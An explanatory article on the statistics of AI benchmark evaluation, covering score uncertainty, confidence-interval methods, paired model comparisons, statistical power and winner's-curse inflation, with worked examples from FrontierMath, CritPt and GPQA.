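For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the two testers' scores by the standard error of its own score, which is the typical size of the chance error. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference is 0.55 standard errors, well below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

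None of the eight differences was significant, and the largest were only one standard error. Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points above Epoch AI's. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed, which was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's own. On average, the published scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's.

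Epoch AI acknowledges that it checked only one model per developer on one benchmark, and that its method would not detect a bias in its own tests. The check could also miss fairly large differences, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points from Epoch AI's to count as significantly different.

The standard errors also appear to come mostly from the choice of questions, since Epoch AI tests most models 16 times, which averages out much of the variation between runs. But both testers used the same questions, so this part of the error should largely cancel when their scores are compared. Some differences smaller than 4 points could therefore be real.

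Epoch AI also reports a much larger gap for a model outside the check. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI believes the settings differed but can't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature (which controls how random a model's responses are).

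Testers have fewer choices to make on GPQA than on FrontierMath. The model reads a question and picks an option, usually without tools or a complicated scaffold. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Agreement between companies' scores and independent ones on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on research benchmarks that use tools.

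### What a report must specify

In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave three different scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 within two days. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) lists them as 87.8%, 78% and 83%, which correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on 41 private problems. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, but the first change here was a drop of almost 10 points.

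Two scores are comparable only if the following details match, or if someone has measured the effect of the differences.

| What to report | Example of a difference that matters |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | FrontierMath before or after the June 2026 corrections |
| Subset | 180 problems or 290 |
| Model version and reasoning effort | The o3 preview or the released o3; medium or high effort |
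| Tools | None, code, or code and web search |
| Scaffold | A single response or nine cooperating agents |
| Budget for each problem | 100,000 tokens or 1,000,000 |
| Number of attempts and how they were combined | GPT-5's FrontierMath score of 29% for an average attempt, or 46% if one success in 32 attempts is enough |

The last row matters because the same attempts can produce very different scores. Suppose a model answers a question five times, getting it right twice and giving three different wrong answers. It earns 0.4 points if the tester averages the attempts, and a full point under pass@5, which requires only one correct answer in five attempts. It also earns a full point if the tester scores only the most common answer, but under that method it would earn nothing if the three wrong answers were the same.

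Choosing the best result after the test can also raise a score. OpenAI's Astra announcement stated that its scores were the maximum at any reasoning effort, so a published score could come from a setting that did well by chance.

Testers should also explain how they treated missing answers. At high reasoning effort, the released o3 answered 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the other 63 as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard, partly because the model tended to finish the easier tasks.

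When a company revises a score, it should say what changed in the test, as Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini. This matters most on a private benchmark, where outsiders can't rerun the test to find out. Epoch AI publishes its prompt and code for FrontierMath, along with full records of models' attempts at the public problems.

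## How uncertain is a single score?

GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (12.5%) in each of its two runs on FrontierMath's Tier 4, but only four of the problems it solved were the same both times. The equal totals were partly luck, and a third run might have produced four or eight correct answers. The total could also have been different with another 48 problems of the same kind.

A score depends partly on chance, both in which questions are on the test and in how the model answers them on a given run. Testers can run the model again to see how much its answers vary, but because the questions stay the same, this doesn't show how much the score would change with different ones.

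### Treating the questions as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A model's score on the test is then an estimate of its average accuracy on the whole population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short account of Miller's paper, calls this population a "question universe" and argues that researchers should care more about the average across it than about the observed score.

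If a model answers each of *n* questions once and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

This covers both sources of chance. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for tests as long as the ones in this field.

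| Test | Questions | Standard error at 20% accuracy | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of First Proof | 10 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, private problems | 41 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| CritPt, test challenges | 70 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, private problems | 285 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, public questions | 2,500 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions. For CritPt, that would mean writing 210 more challenges, which would take more than 8,400 hours at the rate of the first 71.

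### Are hand-picked problems a sample of anything?

One objection to Miller's idea is that nobody drew these questions at random, and there is no list of all research-level problems to draw from. Contributors chose problems from their own specialities that had short, checkable answers, and Humanity's Last Exam then excluded any question that the models of the time could solve.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They used the most recent public programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, so they had every problem from a certain period rather than a random sample. They call treating the problems as a sample from a larger population "an idealisation" and also report results that treat the problems as fixed.

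The right treatment depends on what the reader wants to know. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the choice of questions adds no uncertainty if people care only about those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are published or a set of important open problems. FrontierMath Erdős is close to the second example, since a proof of any of its 68 problems would be valuable in itself. But most benchmarks are meant to measure an ability, so the choice of questions does add uncertainty to their scores.

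According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of questions (generalized accuracy).

The questions in a hand-picked test are best treated as a sample of those the same organisers could have collected by the same process. A confidence interval then shows roughly how much the score might have changed with a different sample. It does not cover the difference between such questions and research problems in general. That difference isn't due to chance, so adding more questions of the same kind would not reduce it. The uncertainty about a model's research ability is therefore larger than the interval.

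### Where the usual formula fails

GPT-5 Pro gave six correct answers out of 48, a score of 12.5%. The standard error is √(0.125 × 0.875/48), or 4.8 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. This interval is wide and slightly misplaced, and the formula becomes less accurate as scores approach 0% or 100%.

GPT-4o solved none of CritPt's 70 test challenges. With *p* = 0, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but 70 failures don't prove that the model could never solve such a problem. With one to three correct answers, the lower end of the interval is negative on any test with at least 14 questions. GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 on the revised Tier 4 gives an interval that goes up to 102%.

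All these failures happen because the formula estimates the size of the chance error from the observed score, and when that score is near 0% or 100%, a small change in luck changes the estimate a lot. Three other methods avoid the problem.

The **Wilson interval** calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead. It includes every true accuracy that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. For six out of 48, the upper limit is 24.7%. A model with that true accuracy would have a standard error of 6.2 points, and 1.96 times 6.2 is the distance from 24.7% down to 12.5%. Solving for both limits gives the formula, with *z* = 1.96:

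[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The **exact interval**, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the probability of each possible number of correct answers instead of a bell-curve approximation. It excludes any true accuracy at which a result at least as high as the observed one, or a result at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. For a score of zero out of 70, the upper limit is the true accuracy *a* at which a model would fail all 70 questions with probability 2.5%. Solving (1 − *a*)⁷⁰ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of about 5.1%.

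The **Bayesian interval** starts from a *prior*, an assumption about how likely each true accuracy was before the test. The simplest prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the test, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number correct) and 1 + (number wrong). For six correct out of 48, this is Beta(7, 43), and its middle 95% runs from 5.9% to 24.8%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this range. The same can't be said of a confidence interval, because its 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true accuracy over many tests.

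| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 70 (GPT-4o, CritPt) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 0% to 5.1% | 0.04% to 5.1% |
| 1 of 48 (Grok 4, Tier 4) | −2.0% to 6.1% | 0.4% to 10.9% | 0.1% to 11.1% | 0.5% to 10.9% |
| 6 of 48 (GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4) | 3.1% to 21.9% | 5.9% to 24.7% | 4.7% to 25.2% | 5.9% to 24.8% |
| 40 of 41 (GPT-6 Astra, Tier 4) | 92.8% to 102.3% | 87.4% to 99.6% | 87.1% to 99.9% | 87.4% to 99.4% |

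The three better methods nearly agree, so the choice among them matters little. With all three, most of the uncertainty lies above a low score and below a high one. For example, Grok 4's score of 2% is compatible with a true accuracy of 10%.

### How often does a 95% interval contain the true value?

Nobody knows a real model's true accuracy, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), checked the methods on simulated models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They then measured each method's *coverage*, which is how often its interval contained the true accuracy. They repeated everything five times, and the results barely changed.

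On the 100-question tests, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it about one and a half times as often as they should. They missed it even more often on shorter tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test length. The exact intervals contained the true accuracy often enough but were wider than necessary.

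The bootstrap, another popular method, did about as badly as the usual formula. It draws repeatedly from the model's actual results to create thousands of imaginary tests, then measures how much their scores vary. If the model got every question wrong, every imaginary test also scores zero, so the bootstrap, like the usual formula, gives an interval of zero width. Arawjo (2026) ran separate simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, which would rule out a round of First Proof.

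The 92.5% coverage is an average over true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but models score near the bottom of that range on new research benchmarks. A model with a true accuracy of 2% will get every question wrong on a 70-question test about 24% of the time, and the usual formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The interval also misses the true value in the rare cases where the model does unusually well. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 75% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

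The Bayesian method's intervals were too wide on short tests when Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from narrower ranges, such as one centred on 17%, because the prior still treated every accuracy as equally likely. A tester could use a prior that favours low accuracies, but would have to defend that choice to readers who might expect something else.

Miller recommends the usual formula but assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues argue against the formula but accept it for tests with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller less than it first appears. For Humanity's Last Exam, the formula and the alternatives give almost the same interval. For Tier 4 and CritPt, testers should use one of the alternatives.

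### What do extra runs buy?

A model's answers can change from one run to the next because it picks its words partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other causes, including small differences in how hardware does calculations and random events in the test environment.

Suppose a model attempts each of *n* questions *K* times, and the tester averages all the results. Each question has a *solve rate*, the share of attempts on which the model would succeed in the long run. The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, then has two parts:

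variance = (variance of the solve rates)/*n* + (mean within-item variance)/(*nK*)

The variance of a score has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from variation in the model's answers to the same question. For a question with solve rate *r*, the within-item variance is *r*(1 − *r*), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. Running the model more times on each question reduces only the second part, while adding questions reduces both.

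Miller considers a case where solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the solve rates is 1/12, and the mean within-item variance is 1/6. Running every question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can cut it by at most two-thirds, which would make the standard error 42% smaller.

Real solve rates are often less evenly spread. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 LeetCode problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems were either solved in all five runs or failed in all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model whose answers varied most. But they ran the models at a low temperature, which makes answers more repeatable, so extra runs could narrow the interval more at higher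 temperatures.

Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier scores, but Miller advises against it. In the even-spread example, suppose that a temperature of zero makes the model always give its more likely answer. Every solve rate above one-half then becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. The score no longer varies between runs, but only because the model repeats the same answers. The variance of the solve rates has tripled, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs cannot reduce it. The average accuracy can also change, so the score may not reflect the model people use.

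*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds a third source of chance, the wording of the prompt. Repeated runs with the same wording don't show how much the wording affects the score. Averaging over several equivalent wordings would reduce this part of the error.

### GPT-5's 4.0% on CritPt

CritPt shows how much the spread of solve rates matters at low scores. GPT-5 scored 4.0% without tools, or 14 correct answers in 350 attempts, with five attempts at each of the 70 test challenges.

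On the stricter measure, which counts only challenges consistently solved, meaning in at least four of the five runs, GPT-5 scored 2.9%, or two challenges. Those two account for eight to ten of the 14 correct answers, and the other 68 for four to six. The 4.0% is therefore an average over challenges with very different chances of success, not GPT-5's chance on a typical one. If it had a 4% chance on every challenge, the probability of consistently solving two or more would be less than one in a million.

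Zhu and colleagues give totals but not the number of correct runs for each test challenge, so the standard error can only be narrowed down to a range. In the most concentrated case, GPT-5 solved two challenges five times, one three times and one once. The calculation is:

1. The observed solve rates are 1, 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 66 zeros. Their variance is 0.0332.
2. The mean within-item variance is 0.0071. (This includes a correction factor of 5/4, because the solve rates are themselves estimates from five runs.)
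3. The observed solve rates vary partly because of luck in the five runs. Subtracting 0.0071/5 from the figure in step 1 leaves 0.0317 for the variance of the true solve rates.
4. The variance of the score is 0.0317/70 + 0.0071/350, or 0.00047. The standard error is the square root of this, 2.2 percentage points.

In the most spread-out case, GPT-5 solved two challenges four times each and six others once. The table compares the two in percentage points.

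| Runs per challenge | Standard error, most concentrated case | Standard error, most spread-out case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Four extra runs therefore helped slightly to moderately, and hundreds more would add little. Extra runs are cheap, though, as GPT-5's 350 attempts cost an average of $0.27 each, or about $95 in total, while a physicist needs about a week to create a single new challenge.

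The Wilson formula, applied to a score of 4% on 70 questions, gives a rough 95% interval of 1.3% to 11.5% for GPT-5's accuracy on challenges of this kind. This interval is a little too wide because it ignores the extra runs, which reduce the uncertainty.

Treating the 350 attempts as 350 separate questions gives a standard error of 1.0 point, about half the correct value for estimating accuracy on new challenges. Zhou and colleagues found the same on LeetCode, where pooling the runs made intervals about two times too narrow for new problems. It also made them about two times too wide for the fixed set, because the pooled formula counts differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. On CritPt, the standard error for these particular 70 challenges is only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

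The mistake is most misleading for the models that scored zero. If GPT-4o's 350 failures were on 350 different questions, they would put its accuracy below about 1%. But a model that reliably solves 5% of such challenges could also fail all 350 times if it was unlucky in the 70 challenges it got. The upper limit on GPT-4o's accuracy should therefore stay at about 5%.

Most of the other scores on CritPt are based on very few correct answers. Claude Opus 4's 0.3% is one success in 350 attempts, and o3's 1.1% is four successes. Their ranking is weak evidence of which model is better at physics.

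### How reliable is "consistently solved"?

The stricter measure is useful because a physicist who has to check every answer gains little from a model that is right one time in five. Without tools, none of the other models consistently solved any challenge, though six gave at least one correct answer. GPT-5 gave 33 correct answers with code and 41 with code and web search, and between about half and three-quarters of these came from challenges it consistently solved.

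But five runs are too few to measure reliability well. A model with an 80% solve rate on a challenge would meet the standard only 74% of the time, and one with a 60% solve rate would still meet it 34% of the time. Zhu and colleagues say they do not claim that five runs are statistically sufficient or that being right 80% of the time makes a model highly reliable.

It is easy to read too much into five runs. On the public quantum challenge from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in four of five runs with code, but in only two of five when it could also search the web. The difference may be due to chance, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as an unexpected drop in performance. If web search made no difference and six of the ten runs succeeded, at least four of those successes would fall in the code-only runs about 26% of the time.

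### Do questions or runs add more noise?

Zhou and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty came from the questions. Wang, who analysed results from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, found that variation between runs usually contributes more. The two findings are compatible because Wang measured the uncertainty of the difference between two models on the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so the comparison cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions, but not the luck in each model's answers. A single score involves no comparison, so neither kind of luck cancels out. Temperature also affects which source is larger. On a programming benchmark, Wang found that the questions contributed more at a temperature of 0.2 and the runs contributed more at 0.8.

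*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about 1% of the variation in results to "repeat effects", which are shifts that affect a whole run, such as a system doing better than usual across the board. It attributes nearly three-quarters to the benchmarks, the systems, the difficulty of the items and the ways these combine. Luck on individual answers would mostly fall in the remaining quarter, which the analysis leaves unexplained, so the 1% figure does not show that scores hardly vary from run to run.

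Testers can make such a split for their own benchmark if they keep the result of every attempt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST framework mentioned earlier, uses a model that estimates the difficulty of each item as well as the sources of variation. The organisers of a private benchmark could publish these figures without revealing a question. Zhou and colleagues say two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate, and they consider getting that estimate a better reason to repeat a test than the small gain in precision.

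### Questions that come from the same source

So far, we have treated each question as an independent draw. But several questions often come from the same source, such as a passage of text, a research project or an author, and a model that can answer one of them is more likely to answer the rest. The test then provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

If each source supplies *m* questions, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

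design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *ρ* measures how alike the results are within a source. It is 0 if results on questions from the same source are no more alike than results on any others, and 1 if the model gets each source's questions all right or all wrong. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With five questions per source and a *ρ* of 0.5, it would be 73% larger.

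*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how shared templates affect the uncertainty of a score on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so it contained the model's true score 99% of the time in the first case but only 51% of the time in the second.

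Sources mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical *ρ* of about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Testers can correct for known groups by calculating *clustered standard errors*, which use the actual similarity of results within each group. In Miller's examples with Anthropic's models, these were 1.1 times as large as the simple ones on one reading test and three times as large on another. The correction needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu found that a related method had only 85% coverage with ten templates, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered standard errors were too small on short tests.

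CritPt's 187 test checkpoints are clearly grouped, since they come from 70 challenges. The challenges themselves may also be grouped, since three concern closely related models of gravity or the early universe and two involve the same unusual quantum state. About 60 mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's original 300 problems, roughly five each, and some may have used a favourite technique more than once. Neither benchmark has a published value of *ρ*. If *ρ* were 0.1 for FrontierMath problems by the same person, the standard errors would be about 18% larger than the simple formula gives. The organisers know who wrote each problem, so they could estimate *ρ*.

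### Reading the error bars on a chart

Developers who show error bars often draw them one standard error long in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide, so these bars make the uncertainty look about half as large. For GPT-5 Pro's 12.5%, the one-standard-error bar would run from 8% to 17%, and the 95% interval from 3% to 22%.

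Arawjo (2026) reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that people tend to read an error bar as almost certainly containing the true value, whether it shows a standard error or a confidence interval. Arawjo also found that the bars were often labelled vaguely or not at all. Scale AI published scores with an unexplained "±" figure, Anthropic described how it computed its bars but not what they showed, and Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Arawjo found only one organisation, the evaluator METR, that drew 95% intervals.

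If an error bar shows one standard error, doubling it gives a rough 95% interval. This doesn't work for scores near zero, where the bar should be longer above the score than below it. A model with no correct answers may have no visible bar to double.

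## When is the difference between two scores larger than chance?

In 2025, Epoch AI gave the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 to three AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer. Epoch AI announced a new record for GPT-5 Pro but added that its one-problem lead over Deep Think was not statistically significant.

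GPT-5 Pro's second run makes the lead look even smaller. Each run solved six problems, but together they solved eight, so two runs of the same model had different results on four problems.

### Counting the questions where two models differ

When two models have answered the same questions, the best way to compare them is question by question, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Questions that both models solve, or both fail, add the same amount to both scores, so they contain no information about the difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. The difference depends only on the questions that exactly one model solves.

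The standard test for such results is the exact McNemar test, which is a form of the sign test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses it to compare models in these steps:

1. Count the questions that only the first model solves (*b*) and those that only the second solves (*c*).
2. Suppose the models are equally good. Each of these *b* + *c* questions is then equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss.
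3. Calculate the probability that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the questions did, in either direction. This is the two-sided *p*-value.

If a new model solves five questions that the old one failed and loses none, *p* is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, just above the usual 5% threshold. With six such questions, *p* is 0.031. A gain is therefore significant only if the new model solves at least six questions that the old one failed, however long the test is. It needs more than six if it also fails any that the old one solved.

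| Questions lost | Gains needed for *p* < 0.05 | Net lead | Lead on 41 problems | Lead on 70 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 points | 11 points |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 24 points | 14 points |

The totals for GPT-5 Pro and Deep Think allow several splits. Models had solved only nine Tier 4 problems by then, including those in this comparison, so the two systems must have solved at least two of the same problems. The split was therefore 1–0, 2–1, 3–2 or 4–3. In each case *p* is 1, because an odd number of coin tosses always leaves one side ahead by at least one.

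Much larger leads can also be due to chance. *PriorProof* (2026) compared its own measure of a proof's novelty with a language model's judgments on 76 test items. The language model was right on 15 items where the measure was wrong, and the reverse happened on eight. The language model therefore led by 9 points, but *p* is 0.21. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models differed by 14.3 points in one condition, with a *p* of 0.39. A test of 28 questions would produce these figures if one model alone was right on eight and the other alone was right on four.

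Outsiders usually see only the total scores on a private benchmark, but these are enough to rule out some claims. If each model had one run, a lead of five questions or fewer cannot be significant. In First Proof's October 2026 round, for example, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. The problems that only one of them solved must have split 2–0 or 3–1, so *p* is at least 0.5. Organisers could publish *b* and *c* for each pair of models, which would let readers test larger leads without revealing anything about the questions.

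### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Two models can clearly differ even when their error bars overlap, though readers often treat such models as equal. Suppose an old model solves four of CritPt's 70 challenges, and a new one solves the same four and eight more. Their 95% Wilson intervals, 2% to 14% and 10% to 28%, overlap. But the new model solved all eight of the challenges that only one model solved, which gives a *p* of 0.008.

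There are two reasons for this. Two 95% intervals of equal length stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a gap of 2.8 is enough for significance even if the models answered different questions. The bars also include luck in the choice of questions, and much of this cancels out when both models answer the same ones. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

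√(*SE*_A² + *SE*_B² − 2*r* × *SE*_A × *SE*_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. If the models have equal standard errors and *r* is 0.5, the difference has the same standard error as either score. With no correlation, it would be 41% larger. Wang found that on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference was indeed close to that of a single score.

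Bars that show one standard error can instead make a difference look significant when it isn't. They stop overlapping when the scores are two standard errors apart, which gives a *p* of about 0.16 if the models answered separate questions.

Wang points out that a single error bar for each model can't show whether a difference is larger than chance, because the right margin depends on which two models are compared. Two similar models tend to solve the same questions, so a small gap between them can be significant even if the same gap between two very different models would not be.

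Wang also shows how much the method of analysis matters. Two versions of a model started from the same point in training, and one scored higher than the other on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified throughout the training that followed. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis, which compares the two versions task by task, put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five successive stages of training raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tests.

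### How many questions are needed to detect a doubling?

Suppose an old model can solve 4% of research questions of some kind, and a new one can solve 8%. Whether a test detects this depends on its *power*, which is the chance of a significant result when a difference of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If each model answers its own set of questions, each set needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

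questions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 4% and 8%, this gives about 550 questions for each model, or 1,100 in all.

Testing both models on the same questions greatly reduces how many are needed. If the new model solves everything the old one did plus another 4% of the questions, 150 questions yield the necessary six additional correct answers on average. But about 44% of such tests would yield fewer than six. Reaching 80% power takes about 200 questions.

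Even that is optimistic, because a better model will usually fail some questions that the old one solved. When GPT-5 Pro took the test again, it failed two of the six questions it had solved before. If the new model fails a third of the questions the old model solved but still reaches 8% overall, the test needs roughly 330 questions.

Running each model several times also helps. Miller gives a general formula for paired questions:

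*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K*_A + *σ*_B²/*K*_B) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the true gap, and *ω*² measures how much the difference between the two models' solve rates varies from question to question. Each *σ*² is a model's mean within-item variance, and each *K* is the number of times that model was run. As with a single score, more runs shrink only the within-item terms.

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions even when the models' answers don't vary at all, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. This example contains a small slip. The assumptions Miller states make *ω*² equal to 1/12, not 1/9, and the answer then falls to about 730. In another example, with 198 questions, ten runs instead of one lower the smallest gap that the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The same slip makes both figures slightly too high.)

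Small test sets were a problem before research-level benchmarks existed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Card and colleagues of GLUE, a collection of language tests. They found that many of its test sets were too small to distinguish reported record-breaking gains from chance.

### Which gains can the current tests detect?

The table applies these calculations to the main benchmarks, with one run per model. The third column gives the smallest lead that could be significant. The fourth gives the true gain that a test would detect 80% of the time if the new model still solved every question the old one did. The last gives the corresponding gain from a starting score of 10%, when the tester treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions.

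| Test | Questions | Smallest possible significant lead | Detectable gain, no losses | Detectable gain, separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 15 points | 19 points | 25 points |
| CritPt | 70 | 9 points | 11 points | 18 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 285 | 2 points | 3 points | 8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 2.5 points |

Suppose a company's old model can solve 2% of such questions and its new model can solve 10%. Even if the new model can still solve every question the old one could, the gain would be statistically significant only about one time in ten on Tier 4 and half the time on CritPt. On the two larger tests, the gain would almost always be significant.

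Losses raise these thresholds considerably. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, uses 45 items for each comparison, about as many as Tier 4. For 80% power, the gap must be about 18.5 points if two sets of results differ on ten items, and 42.4 points if they differ on all 45.

Small tests can still detect large gains. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, nine more than GPT-5 Pro had in a single run. That difference is significant if GPT-5.2 Pro failed at most four of the six problems that GPT-5 Pro had solved. (GPT-5 Pro later got credit for a seventh problem after a grading error was found, so the lead may be eight. It would then be significant only if GPT-5.2 Pro failed at most two of those seven.) GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, only three more than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is not a significant difference on Tier 4 alone (*p* is at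 least 0.25).

### The top score is partly the luckiest

So far, the tester has chosen the two models before seeing their scores. Headlines are usually about the model with the highest score, which is more likely to have been lucky. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 10%, and each attempts 48 problems. They solve 4.8 on average, but the highest scorer can be expected to solve about nine, or 19%, which is almost twice its true accuracy.

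This is known as the winner's curse. The example assumes that the models' luck is independent, but if they all answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together, so one model is less likely to get ahead by luck. Real differences in ability also reduce the effect. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of such contests, that luck inflates the winner's score most when all the competitors are equally good.

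Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation on 14 benchmarks, mainly of software engineering, customer service and instruction following. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked all 173 models on them. They measured how far the winner's score on this sample exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the results and scaled the average to the full number of tasks.

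Two models shared the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.9 points of it came from luck. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen models scored too close to the leaders to be distinguished from them. Across the 14 benchmarks in the study, luck raised the top score by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points.

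To check the method, the researchers ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The mathematical guarantees assume that some models are exactly tied, which is unlikely, so this check is better evidence that the correction works.

Keeping questions secret does not prevent the winner's curse, which comes from chance rather than leakage. Longer tests reduce it at about the same rate as they reduce the standard error. If the leading models were as close on Tier 4 as on SWE-bench, and their results varied as much, Tier 4's 41 problems would inflate the top score by roughly 3 points, about 3.5 times as much as SWE-bench's 500 tasks do.

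Choosing which pair of models to compare after seeing the scores causes a similar problem. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so some pairs may show a statistically significant difference even if all the models are equally good. A *p*-value for the difference between the highest and lowest scorers means little unless it is adjusted for this choice.

### Choosing the best reasoning setting

A company can also select the luckiest result from a single model, because many models have several reasoning-effort settings. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of its results for the original CritPt. The "Xhigh" setting scored 35.7%, "Max" scored 35.4% and "High" scored 32.9%.

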